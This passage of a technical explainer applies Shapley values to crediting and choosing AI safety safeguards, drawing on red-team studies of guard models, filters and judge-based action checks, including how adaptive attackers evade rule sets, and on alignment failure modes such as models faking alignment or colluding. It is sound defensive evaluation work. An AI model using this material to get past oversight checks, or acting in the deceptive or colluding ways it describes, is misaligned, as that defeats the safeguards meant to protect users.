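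Changes in scoring can also alter a ranking. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) reports that Banzhaf rankings were the most stable under such changes on nearly every dataset tested. Diehl and Wilson, as described earlier, found a clear advantage for only one of their three kinds of change.

### What to report

A report should give the number of runs for each combination of safety measures and state what changed between runs. "Ten runs" could mean ten trained models or one model that answered every prompt ten times. A clearer description would be "five trained models, each tested on the same 200 attacks with three answers per attack."

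Credits and pair terms have errors of different sizes, so each needs its own interval, and the report should state what was resampled. If all cells share the same seeds, the designer can calculate all the credits and pair terms for each seed and measure how much they vary. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) takes a similar approach to players whose data are random, estimating the mean and variance of each Shapley value over repeated draws. To include variation between attacks, the designer can resample seeds and attacks together, keeping the same selection in every cell. Three seeds give only ten distinct bootstrap resamples, so with that few seeds it is better to print the result for each one.

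The report should also give the share of resamples in which the ranking stays the same. In the running example, with one run per cell and independent, normally distributed errors of 4 points, A would rank above C in about 99 per cent of experiments. A would rank above B in half of them, and more runs would not change that, because A and B have equal true credits.

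## What happens when attackers adapt to the portfolio?

An ordinary value function scores every coalition against the same attacks, chosen in advance. A real attacker can look for attacks that the deployed coalition fails to stop. This adaptation can completely change the interaction between two safeguards without changing their Shapley values.

Suppose safeguard A stops every attack of type X and no others, and safeguard B stops every attack of type Y and no others, as in the simplified case of data filtering and circuit breaking. The middle column below gives scores against an even mix of the two types. The right-hand column gives scores against an attacker who knows which safeguards are on and uses whichever type works better.

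| | Even mix of X and Y | Attacker picks the better type |
|---|---|---|
| Value with neither safeguard | 0 | 0 |
| Value with A only | 50 | 0 |
| Value with B only | 50 | 0 |
| Value with both | 100 | 100 |
| Interaction | 0 | +100 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 50 | 100 |
| Shapley value of each | 50 | 50 |

A and B are interchangeable under both scores, and the total is 100 both times, so symmetry and efficiency require the credits to be the same. The credits therefore don't show that each safeguard is worthless against the adaptive attacker unless the other is on.

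If only some attackers adapt, the score is a weighted average of the two columns. With one attacker in five adapting, each safeguard alone scores 40 and the interaction is +20.

### Credits for a worst-case score

The score for the even mix is the average of the scores on X and Y, while the adaptive attacker's score is the lower of the two:

$$v_{\text{mix}}(S) = \tfrac12 v_X(S) + \tfrac12 v_Y(S), \qquad v_{\text{worst}}(S) = \min\{v_X(S),\, v_Y(S)\}.$$

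Additivity lets a designer average the credits for X and Y to get the credits for the mix, but it does not apply to a minimum. The table illustrates the difference by adding a third safeguard, C, which, like B, works only on type Y. It compares two ways B and C might work. Each cell lists the credits of A, B and C in that order.

| How B and C stop type Y | Credits on X | Credits on Y | Credits on the mix | Worst-case credits |
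|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one stops all of it | 100, 0, 0 | 0, 50, 50 | 50, 25, 25 | 66.7, 16.7, 16.7 |
| They stop it only when both are on | 100, 0, 0 | 0, 50, 50 | 50, 25, 25 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |

The two rows have the same credits on each type but different worst-case credits, so the credits on each type don't determine the worst-case credits. A designer who has kept every coalition's score on each type can still calculate them by taking the lower score for each coalition and computing Shapley values from those scores.

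Worst-case credits also have a drawback. If a third type of attack gets past all the safeguards, every coalition has a worst-case value of zero, so every credit is zero. The designer learns that some attack gets past the whole portfolio, but nothing about how the individual safeguards perform against the other types.

### Who gets to respond

The worst-case value function comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding book on game theory. As Gromova, Marova and Gromov (2019) describe it in *A substitute for the classical Neumann–Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games*, the coalition chooses a strategy, the remaining players see it and respond in the way that hurts the coalition most, and $v(S)$ is the best payoff the coalition can guarantee. Economists have objected that outsiders rarely care only about hurting a coalition. This objection is weaker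 for safeguards, because an attacker does want them to fail.

A coalition of safeguards faces an outside attacker, though, whereas a coalition in the original games faces the players left out of it. Safeguards therefore need not satisfy a theorem about those games, which says that two coalitions with no members in common can always guarantee at least as much together as the sum of what they guarantee separately. For example, two identical filters that each guarantee 60 stopped attacks still guarantee only 60 together.

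Gromova and colleagues compare several value functions that differ in which players may choose a new strategy for each coalition. The right-hand column of the table gives a similar test of safeguards.

| Value function | Coalition's strategy | Opponents' strategy | Similar test of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (von Neumann and Morgenstern) | Best for this coalition | Most harmful response | Retune the settings, then search for new attacks |
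| δ | Best for this coalition | Fixed in advance | Retune the settings, then replay stored attacks |
| ζ | Fixed in advance | Most harmful response | Keep the settings and search for new attacks |
| η | Fixed in advance | Fixed in advance | Keep the settings and replay stored attacks |

The α version needs a separate optimisation for each of the $2^n - 1$ nonempty coalitions. The η version, which Gromova and colleagues introduced, needs the least computation. Replaying stored attacks is likewise the easiest way to test safeguards, but it can make them look much stronger than they are. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, resisted previously tested attacks for hijacking AI agents much better than the earlier version had. When NIST's evaluators developed new attacks for the upgraded model, the measured success rate rose sharply.

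Finding the attacker's most harmful response is a separate problem. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (2026) studies a defender who commits to a defence and an attacker who observes it before acting. For the class of systems it covers, solving a finite number of linear programs gives the exact margin the defender can guarantee. No comparable method exists for language models. Evaluators search for attacks, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists. The measured $v(S)$ is therefore an upper bound on the protection the coalition guarantees, and the gap can differ between coalitions.

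An experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed shows how this can distort a credit. On Llama-2-7b-chat, an older model that refuses readily, their attack succeeded on 15 per cent of harmful requests with no safeguards. When they added a single safeguard, which queries the model on scrambled copies of the prompt, a new search succeeded on 50 per cent. Taken literally, these figures give the safeguard alone an effect of −35 points. They then tested both systems on the prompts that the second search had found. These succeeded 42 per cent of the time without the safeguard and 53 per cent with it, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.09). Most of the apparent harm arose because the search against the undefended model had missed attacks that would have worked. Also testing each coalition on the attacks found against the others, and scoring it on the most successful set, would reduce this error.

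### Failing on the same attack

An adaptive attacker looks for attacks that get past every safeguard at once, so a designer needs to know how often the safeguards fail together. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of attacks that two safeguards let through when both face the same inputs, and let $r$ be the correlation between their failures. The share that gets past both is

$$p_{12} = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

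Two independent safeguards with failure rates of 10 and 20 per cent let 2 per cent of attacks through. If their failures are instead correlated with $r = 0.5$, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.12, or 6 percentage points, and 8 per cent get through. The correlation for this pair cannot exceed 0.67, because the two safeguards cannot fail together more often than the better one fails.

Measured by the share of attacks stopped, the interaction of these two safeguards is 0.92 − 0.9 − 0.8 = −0.78. Independent safeguards would give −0.72, so only the remaining −0.06 reflects shared failure. This remainder is the second term of the formula with its sign reversed. Although successful attacks increase fourfold, the credits fall only from 54 and 44 points to 51 and 41.

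Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures among checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. One check was a set of 174 fixed pattern-matching rules applied to the action's text, and four were language models acting as judges. The test set contained 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. The table shows two of the pairs, with referrals to a human counted as catches. The interactions follow from Yang's miss rates.

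| Pair | Misses by each | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses | Interaction | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | −77.3 | −77.5 |
| Two judges | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | −84.1 | −80.0 |

Four times as many harmful actions got past both judges as got past both the rules and the judge, and the correlation between the two judges' failures was about 0.43. The interaction terms don't show this difference, because they are similar for the two pairs.

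Yang also found that a check's accuracy alone does not predict how much it adds to other checks. An extra pack of rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, with referrals now counted as misses. But the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, so the rule set contributed no more to those groups than before.

Nobody tried to evade the checks in this study, and Yang warns that the results are not worst-case figures. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them and then concentrate on misleading the judge. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9 per cent of the harmful actions in one part of the test set, which covered subjects the rules were not written for.

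### Seven safeguards and three kinds of joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that "failing together" could mean:

- Shared vulnerability by behaviour: researchers attack each safeguard separately and check whether the same harmful requests succeed. The prompts that carry the requests can differ.
- Failure on the same input: every safeguard receives the same prompts. The formula for $p_{12}$ applies to this quantity.
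- Success against the assembled stack: researchers attack the whole system as a developer would deploy it.

None of these determines the others. For example, two safeguards might both fail against attacks that seek the same harmful answer, even though each would have blocked the prompt that defeated the other.

The seven safeguards were a filter for improbable text, a filter for unusual tokens, a guard model, two probes that read the main model's activations at different depths, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the scrambled-copies method. The results below are for Vicuna-7B, and a "behaviour" is one of the 100 harmful requests.

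To get a baseline for shared vulnerability, the researchers repeatedly attacked the model with no safeguards on and compared which behaviours each run obtained. The correlations between runs were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, with a mean of 0.62, so two attacks agree about this much even without safeguards. The 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. None was distinguishable from the baseline. Five were above it, but by at most 0.026, and the typical 95 per cent interval for a pair was 0.34 wide.

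The safeguards are still far from independent, with correlations near 0.6. Most of the correlation arose because some behaviours are easier to obtain from the model than others, whatever protects it. Holding constant how often each behaviour succeeded against the undefended model cut the average correlation by 71 per cent, from 0.585 to 0.171. Difficulty accounted for 83 per cent of the correlation under a second statistical method. A designer therefore could not use the correlations to identify which two safeguards were near-substitutes. Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but the guard let so little through that there was hardly any variation to correlate.

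On 800 shared prompts, the failures of the filter for improbable text and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1. Neither had blocked any prompts, so both passed on the model's own answers. Two more safeguards did the same for at least 770 of the 800 prompts. The researchers discovered this by also scoring the undefended model on those prompts. The high correlation is easy to misread, but here it showed that the safeguards were inactive, which makes them close to null players on these attacks.

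The researchers compared the measured attack success rate against the assembled stack with a prediction. The prediction counts a behaviour as obtainable only if the separate attacks on every member had obtained it. The six safeguards other than the guard let through 57 per cent, when the prediction was 47 per cent. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to members affecting one another once assembled.

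Random variation between searches could produce a similar gap. Each search against the undefended model succeeds on 74 per cent of behaviours, and the results of two such searches have a correlation of 0.62. By the formula, both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67 per cent. Combining two runs this way would therefore predict a seven-point improvement with no safeguards in place. The researchers also attacked four pairs as assembled systems and found gaps of 7 to 9 points, about what random variation would produce. None of the four pairs let through less than its stronger member alone.

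### One dominant guard and a second attack

With all seven safeguards on, attacks succeeded on 2.3 per cent of behaviours, 72 points lower than with none. The guard model alone cut the success rate by 71 points, and removing it from the full portfolio raised the rate by 55 points. The tests cover 14 of the 128 coalitions, too few to calculate Shapley values. But if the guard's contribution to every other coalition also lies between 55 and 71 points, so does its Shapley value.

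The researchers then repeated the single-safeguard tests with a second family of attacks, which used a different method and about a thirtieth as many prompts per behaviour.

| Safeguard | Success, first family | Effect alone | Success, second family | Effect alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | | 22% | |
| Guard model | 3% | 71 | 19% | 3 |
| Scrambled copies | 65% | 9 | 19% | 3 |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | −1 | 7% | 15 |
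| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 2 | 24% | −2 |

The second attack family probably did worse against most of the safeguards because it had fewer attempts, but that cannot explain why it succeeded six times as often against the guard. The effect of the guard on its own fell from 71 points to 3, which is small enough to be chance, while the refusal prompt went from useless to the most effective of the seven safeguards. An attribution based on only one family would have misjudged both the guard and the refusal prompt.

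If the attacker can choose between the two attack families, the worst-case attack success rate for each safeguard is the higher of its two figures. By this measure, the guard alone reduces attack success from 74 to 19 per cent, still more than any other single safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the particular combination of stack, attacker and target model, and that a report should name all three.

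Combining the safeguards also increased refusals of harmless requests, which no attacker had altered. In separate tests, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused under at least one safeguard. The combined stack refused those 60 and 23 others. A score that penalizes false refusals therefore also requires measuring whole coalitions, because the separate tests would have missed more than a quarter of the refusals.

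### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Researchers have much less data on joint failure for alignment techniques, which try to give a model safe aims or behaviour in the first place. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) approaches the question by argument, beginning with an example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated.

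They then judged seven techniques against seven failure modes, which they define as conditions where a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- developers are unwilling to pay what the technique costs in money or performance
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- AI systems collude with one another
- training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave more widely
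- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- alignment training generalises in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai think three techniques that fit easily into current training methods share almost all of these failure modes: reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. The exceptions are that none of the three is too costly, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback avoids collusion because no second AI takes part.

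A more promising pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode that clearly affects both. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the other techniques. This amounts to choosing a technique for its marginal contribution to the portfolio rather than for how well it works on its own.

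The analysis contains no failure rates, so it cannot supply the $r$ in the formula. Two techniques with the same failure mode might still fail on different occasions. Some of the paper's judgements are also inconsistent. In iterated amplification, a human splits hard tasks among AI helpers and trains a stronger model on the results. The paper's table lists this technique as not prone to early deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and its lists of techniques and failure modes are not exhaustive. Several of the techniques assume different ways of building a model, so a developer might not be able to combine them into the coalitions that a value function requires.

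### The order of the layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their stack in one fixed order, with filters that need little compute first and the safeguards that change the model's output last. They say that the same seven components in another order would be a different system, whose results could not be inferred from theirs. The value $v(S)$ depends only on which safeguards are on, so it cannot represent the effect of their order.

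Shapley's 1951 working paper included an axiom requiring a player's credit to depend only on the coalition values, whatever economic or engineering structure produced them. He left it out of the version published two years later, as Dubey (2024) recounts in *Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value*. For safeguards, that structure includes the order of the layers.

The order of the safeguards doesn't affect which prompts get through if each safeguard reads the original prompt and can only block it. Order matters when one safeguard changes what the next one receives, as with Luo and Han's safety reminder and worked examples of refusals, which cut attack success by 18.1 and 12.1 per cent respectively when used separately.

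Game theorists have extended the Shapley value to such cases by giving each ordered coalition its own value. *Implementation and Computation of a Value for Generalized Characteristic Function Games* (Michalak, Szczepański and colleagues, 2014) describes the two main extensions. The Nowak–Radzik value is what a player adds at the end of the existing sequence, averaged over all sequences. The Sánchez–Bergantiños value first averages the values of all orderings of the same members and then applies the ordinary Shapley formula. If every ordering of the same members has the same value, the game is an ordinary one, as *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) notes, and both extensions give the Shapley value.

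Luo and Han's figures show how far the four possible answers differ:

| Rule | Credit to reminder | Credit to examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, reminder always first | 13.95 | 7.95 | 21.9 |
| Shapley value, examples always first | 18.25 | 12.25 | 30.5 |
| Nowak–Radzik value | 18.25 | 7.95 | 26.2 |
| Sánchez–Bergantiños value | 16.1 | 10.1 | 26.2 |

The total of 26.2 is the average of two systems' results, and neither system achieves it. The two extensions suit a designer who has not settled the order, or a system that varies it at random. A designer who knows the order should keep the remaining safeguards in that sequence when switching others off, and report the order with the credits. Testing every order is rarely practical, because seven safeguards have 128 coalitions when order is ignored and 13,700 when it is counted.

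## Can a designer choose which safeguards to keep from these numbers?

Dividing credit, removing a safeguard, adding one and choosing a set of a given size are different decisions, and each depends on different coalition values. The table shows the result of each for the running example, in which A and B stop the same 60 attacks and C stops 20 others.

| Decision | Quantity that answers it | Running example | Combinations to test |
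|---|---|---|---|
| Divide credit for the full portfolio | Shapley values | A 30, B 30, C 20 | $2^n$ |
| Remove one safeguard | Leave-one-out effects | A 0, B 0, C 20 | $n+1$ |
| Add one safeguard to those already running | Marginal contributions to the running set | With only A running: B 0, C 20 | Number of candidates, plus 1 |
| Keep the best $k$ | Values of all coalitions of size $k$ | For two: A and B 60, A and C 80, B and C 80 | $\binom{n}{k}$ |

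A leave-one-out effect is valid for only one removal, as the duplicates A and B show. A team that removes or adds several safeguards one by one therefore has to measure the effects again after each change.

### Room for two safeguards

If the designer can run only two of the three safeguards, choosing the two with the highest credits means keeping A and B, which together stop 60 attacks. Either of them with C stops 80, so A and B are the worst of the three pairs, because the second duplicates the first.

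Pair terms correct this choice. If no effect involves more than two safeguards, the credits and Shapley interaction indices give the value of every coalition:

$$\hat v(S) = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S}\Big(\phi_i - \tfrac12 \sum_{j \neq i} I_{ij}\Big) + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} I_{ij}.$$

The terms in brackets are 60 for A, 60 for B and 20 for C. The formula then gives 60 + 60 − 60 = 60 for A and B, and 60 + 20 + 0 = 80 for A and C, which are the true values.

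The correction fails when groups of three or more safeguards have effects of their own. In the earlier portfolio with the same credits and pair indices, A and C stop 85 attacks, but all three safeguards stop only 80. The formula gives 80 for both, so it doesn't show that adding B makes protection worse. With three safeguards, it always ranks the pairs correctly, because portfolios with the same credits and pair indices differ by the same amount for every pair.

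With four safeguards, even the ranking of pairs can be wrong. If D stops 18 of the 20 attacks that get past A, B and C in the running example, A and C together stop 80 attacks, and A and D stop 78. In a second case, A and B each stop 65 alone and C stops 25. A and B together stop 55, C with either of them stops 75, and all three still stop 80. D still adds 18 to any coalition. All four credits and all six pair indices are the same as in the first case, so the formula still ranks A and C first. But that pair now stops 75 attacks, while A and D stop 83.

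### When ranking by credit works

Most research on selection by Shapley value concerns training data rather than safeguards. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove that, with no assumptions about $v$, no rule for picking the better of two subsets from Shapley values alone has a better worst-case guarantee than guessing. This is because the same Shapley values can come from value functions that rank the two subsets in opposite orders.

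In their example, three data owners get equal credits of 1/3 in two different cases. In the first, each owner has data from a different source, and any two of them score 2/3 together. In the second, two owners have data from the same two sources and the third owner has the rest. The two owners with the same sources score 2/3 together, but either of them scores 1 with the third owner.

Wang and colleagues also found a class of value functions for which the highest credits always give the best subset, whatever its size:

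$$v(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big), \qquad f \text{ increasing}.$$

Each player has a fixed weight $w_i$, and the function $f$ converts the total weight into a score. Replacing a player with a heavier one never lowers the score, whoever else is present, so the heavier player's Shapley value is at least as large. In an additive game, the score equals the total weight.

The running example does not belong to this class, because B would need a greater weight than C to explain why B alone stops more attacks than C alone, but a smaller weight to explain why A stops more attacks when combined with C than with B.

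Independent filters do belong to it, because their effects add on a logarithmic scale. In the earlier three-layer portfolio with independent failures, the two layers with the highest credits, the input classifier and the model's own refusals, together stop 88 per cent of attempts, while the other two pairs stop 85 and 80 per cent.

For this class, though, a designer can also rank safeguards by the effect of each one alone or by its leave-one-out effect. Neither ranking ever reverses the order of the weights, although either can produce ties where $f$ is flat. A designer who is confident that the safeguards fail independently can therefore rank them after $n+1$ tests instead of $2^n$.

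A weaker condition is enough for a single choice of $k$. Wang and colleagues prove that the $k$ players with the highest credits form the best subset of that size if some $k$ players are better than the rest, meaning that replacing a worse player with a better one never lowers the score. Luo and Han's three input guards meet this condition for $k=2$. PromptGuard and OSS, which have the highest credits, together reduce attack success by 82.3 per cent, compared with 76.4 and 69.6 per cent for the other pairs.

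The condition also helps explain the mixed results with training data. When Wang and colleagues used clean datasets, selection by Shapley value was only slightly better than random selection, or worse. When they gave many of the examples false labels, Shapley selection came close to or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. This suggests that credits are more useful for finding a harmful safeguard in a portfolio than for choosing among several good ones that overlap.

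The researchers also fitted $f$ and the weights to the subsets they had already measured, and used the remaining error to predict how well the credits would select safeguards. The credits tended to select well when this error was small, but their performance was hard to predict when it was large. A designer who has sampled part of a large portfolio can run this check without further tests. The check is unnecessary after a full factorial, because the best subset is already in the table of results.

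Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, treat selection as a sequence of choices and describe Shapley values as a short-sighted linear approximation to the best sequence. For value functions with diminishing returns, they analyse how selection gets worse as *curvature* increases. Curvature is the largest percentage drop in any player's effect when it is added last instead of used alone. It is 100 per cent in the running example, where A's effect falls from 60 to 0. It is 88 per cent in the three-layer portfolio, where the output filter's effect falls from 50 to 6, but selecting by credit still gives the correct choice there. High curvature is therefore a reason to check the choice, but it doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong.

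Another remedy is to keep a separate credit for each test item. In the running example, A and B each get ½ for every attack they share, and C gets 1 for each of its own. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, add up the selected players' credits for each item and apply a curve such as $1 - e^{-\lambda x}$ to the total, $x$. The curve flattens as $x$ grows, so a second safeguard against the same attack adds less than the first.

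With $\lambda = 3$, the pair A and C scores 65.6 and the pair A and B scores 57.0, so the method selects the correct pair. With $\lambda = 1$, it selects the wrong one, because A and B score 37.9 and A and C score 36.3. Tian and colleagues found that their results with training data did not depend much on $\lambda$, and their method beat ranking by Shapley value at every subset size they tried. The method needs no extra evaluations, because each evaluation already records the result for every test item.

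### Choosing attacks for building a defence

Zhou and colleagues compared credit-based selection with direct searches for a good subset in an AI safety setting. The players in their study are attacks used to build defences, so the results are only indirect evidence about combinations of safeguards.

The researchers tested selection among ten types of attack on the language model Ministral-3-8B. They put worked examples from the selected attacks in the model's prompt. The score weighted the relative reduction in attack success at 0.8 and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse at 0.2. With no defence, the model scored 0.196 because it refused only about 2 per cent of harmless requests.

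| How the attack types were selected | Score with two types | Score with four types |
|---|---|---|
| At random, average of five subsets | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest attack success rate | 0.572 | 0.861 |
| Highest effect alone | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| Highest leave-one-out effect | 0.645 | 0.562 |
| Greedy selection | 0.854 | 0.940 |
| Search of a surrogate's predictions | 0.854 | 0.940 |

Greedy selection works as in Liu's study, but stops once it reaches the chosen number of types. The *surrogate* is a predictor fitted to a sample of measured subsets. Both methods chose the same attacks. The comparison does not include selection by Shapley value, so the finding that the members with the highest credit need not form the best subset comes from the study's simulations.

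The simulations used 90 artificial value functions with 20 players each. Zhou and colleagues calculated all 1,048,576 coalition values for each function, so they knew the exact credits and the best subset of every size. The table shows how much of the gap between an average random subset and the best subset each method closed.

| Selection method | 1 player | 3 players | 5 players | 7 players | 9 players |
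|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effect alone | 100% | 53% | 47% | 38% | 32% |
| Highest leave-one-out effect | 34% | 36% | 45% | 57% | 64% |
| Highest Shapley value | 65% | 61% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| Greedy selection | 100% | 85% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Search of a surrogate's predictions | 60% | 73% | 74% | 80% | 85% |

Ranking players by their effect alone always identifies the best single player, but it gets worse as the subset grows. Leave-one-out ranking improves with subset size and would be exactly right for choosing 19 of the 20 players. Shapley values give the best of the three rankings for subsets of three or more, but methods that evaluate whole subsets do better. Greedy selection needs 144 evaluations to choose nine players, far fewer than the 1,048,576 needed to compute exact Shapley values.

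The size of the advantage depends on how the researchers built overlapping and complementary players into these functions. If the functions had been purely additive, all three rankings would have found the best subset.

### The dispute over Shapley values in philanthropy

Donors face a similar choice when several of them could fund the same projects. Donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, often estimate their *counterfactual impact*, meaning how much worse the outcome would have been without them. This is a leave-one-out effect with donors as the players. Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values: Better than counterfactuals* (2019) argues that donors should use Shapley values instead.

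In one of the essay's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors give to P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P needs both donations. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has an impact of 10. Two donors who maximise counterfactual impact may therefore choose P and produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each if they fund P and 10 each if they fund Q and R, so Shapley values favour Q and R.

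Sempere claimed that if all agents maximise their own Shapley value per dollar, they also maximise total benefit per dollar. In the informal proof, each dollar is a player, and the projects with the highest credit per dollar are funded first.

Critics answered with another of the essay's examples, the invention of calculus by both Newton and Leibniz. Suppose calculus is worth 100 units, either of them could invent it alone, and another available discovery is worth 10. If both work on calculus, each has a Shapley value of 50. Neither would give up 50 units for the other discovery's 10, so together they produce 100 units instead of 110. Maximising one's own Shapley value therefore need not maximise the total, and a designer who keeps A and B makes the same mistake of choosing by Shapley value.

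One could object that the value of a coalition should instead be the most its members could achieve by dividing the work. Newton and Leibniz together would then be worth 110 and each would have a Shapley value of 55, so they would prefer to divide the work. But finding the 110 requires comparing the possible divisions, and that comparison already identifies the best plan before anyone calculates credits.

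Critics also object that Shapley values can mislead when other people have already made their decisions. If Bob has irrevocably given $1,000 to P, Alice can complete P and produce 15 units, or fund Q and produce 10. If she compared Shapley values of 7.5 for P and 10 for Q, she would choose Q, the worse option. Defenders reply that Bob is no longer a player because his decision is fixed. Alice is then the only player, and her Shapley value for completing P is 15, the same as her counterfactual impact. Some add that large donors rarely face fixed decisions, since other funders adjust their plans to what they expect the large donors to do.

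The same rule applies to safeguards: those that will certainly stay on are part of the background, and only those still under discussion are players. If only one safeguard is under discussion, its Shapley value in this smaller game is its leave-one-out effect or its marginal contribution to the running system, as in the table of decisions.

The problem of who counts as a player also affects comparisons of credit with cost. In another of Sempere's examples, a government spends $60 million to vaccinate 30 per cent of a population of 10 million, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise this to 35 per cent. If the government counts as one player, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten separate agencies, all necessary to its programme, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each. Either way, 500,000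 fewer people would be vaccinated without the reminders. A ranking of safeguards by credit per dollar would similarly depend on how the designer divides the system into parts.

Counterfactual impact also has a weakness when benefits arrive in large steps. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a farmer who needs two people to move a heavy lump of hardened magma. One worker alone cannot move it, so a farmer who expects the next worker to add as little as the last would never hire anyone. They argue that charity evaluators make this mistake when they assess campaigns against harmful social customs, which may achieve little until enough people abandon the custom.

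Greedy selection of safeguards can fail in the same way. Suppose a designer can keep only two of three safeguards: the earlier flagging and blocking components, which stop 50 attacks but only together, and a filter that stops 20 others. Greedy selection takes the filter first. Adding either component alone then stops no more attacks, so the total stays at 20. The Shapley values are 25, 25 and 20, so ranking by Shapley value selects the two components, which stop 50. In the running example, greedy selection does better than ranking, because it takes A or B and then C, and stops 80.

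Choosing safeguards by credit also fails when a group of them works only as a whole and the designer can't keep the whole group. If three components stop 60 attacks when all three are on and none otherwise, each has a credit of 20. A designer with room for two safeguards who followed the ranking would keep two of these components, which stop no attacks without the third, and leave out a filter that stops 19 by itself.

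Côté and Steuwer accept that Shapley values would help in principle when benefits arrive in steps, but point out that donors rarely know what hypothetical coalitions would achieve. A designer can often find out what combinations of safeguards achieve by switching safeguards on and off, but can then compare those combinations directly, without Shapley values.

### How many combinations to test

The next table shows how many combinations each method requires when the designer keeps two safeguards out of five, or four out of ten. Running each combination more than once multiplies every figure by the number of runs.

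| Method | Two of five | Four of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 32 | 1,024 |
| Every combination of the chosen size | 10 | 210 |
| Greedy selection | 9 | 34 |
| Effects alone, or leave-one-out effects | 6 | 11 |
| Fractional factorial that estimates single and pair effects | 16 | 128 |
| Linear surrogate with pair terms, at least | 16 | 56 |

With five safeguards, testing all 32 combinations is usually simplest, because a designer can use the results for all four kinds of decision. Ten safeguards may also be manageable if most are filters. For example, with two forms of training and eight filters, a designer needs four trained models to produce all 1,024 combinations.

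Designers may need far fewer tests for filters that only block requests and all read the original request. A combination of these filters should stop exactly the attacks that at least one of them stops alone. A designer who records which attacks each filter stops, and not just how many, can therefore calculate the value of every combination and test only the best few to check this assumption. Because adding a filter never lowers the value and has diminishing returns, greedy selection reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible value, a guarantee that Tian and colleagues also use.

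A *fractional factorial* tests a balanced part of the full set of combinations, but it mixes some effects together. In the running example, one half of the full factorial contains the empty coalition (0), A and B (60), A and C (80), and B and C (80). The average is 80 with C on and 30 with C off, so C seems to add 50 attacks. In the other half, which contains the three single safeguards and the full portfolio, C seems to remove 10. Across the full factorial, C adds 20 on average. Each half mixes C's effect with the interaction between A and B, and no further analysis of that half can separate them.

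The larger designs in the table avoid this particular mixture, but they cannot separate pair effects from the effects of larger groups, so their pair estimates depend on the larger groups' effects being negligible. With five safeguards, the 16 tests produce 16 estimates, which leaves no results to check that assumption. The assumption calls for caution because the three-way term among Liu's agent components was large, though uncertain.

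Surrogates can be fitted to almost any sample of combinations. Thies and colleagues' simplest surrogate is a linear model with one coefficient for each group of safeguards the designer chooses to include. Each coefficient estimates that group's Harsanyi dividend. For ten safeguards, a model with every single and pair term has 56 coefficients, including the constant, and adding the groups of three raises this to 176. Thies and colleagues warn that linear models are too restrictive when the value function is strongly nonlinear, and prefer decision trees in such cases.

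The measured score of the top-ranked combination is likely to be too high, whichever method finds it, because searching for the highest score favours combinations whose errors happen to be positive. If all 45 pairs of ten safeguards were equally good and each measured score had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score would be about 9 points too high on average. The designer should therefore test the leading combinations again, with new runs and new attacks, before choosing one.

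Limits on cost and false refusals can shorten the search. Running costs often simply add up, so the designer can discard combinations that cost too much before testing them. The designer has to measure false refusals for each combination, because a full stack can refuse harmless requests that no safeguard refuses by itself, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's did. But if every safeguard can only block requests, adding one never reduces false refusals, so once a combination exceeds the false-refusal limit, the designer can skip every larger combination that contains it.

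Suppose, as before, that A wrongly blocks ten harmless requests in 100, while B and C each block two others. A limit of five false refusals in 100 rules out all four coalitions that include A. B and C together wrongly block four requests and stop 80 attacks, as many as the full portfolio stops.
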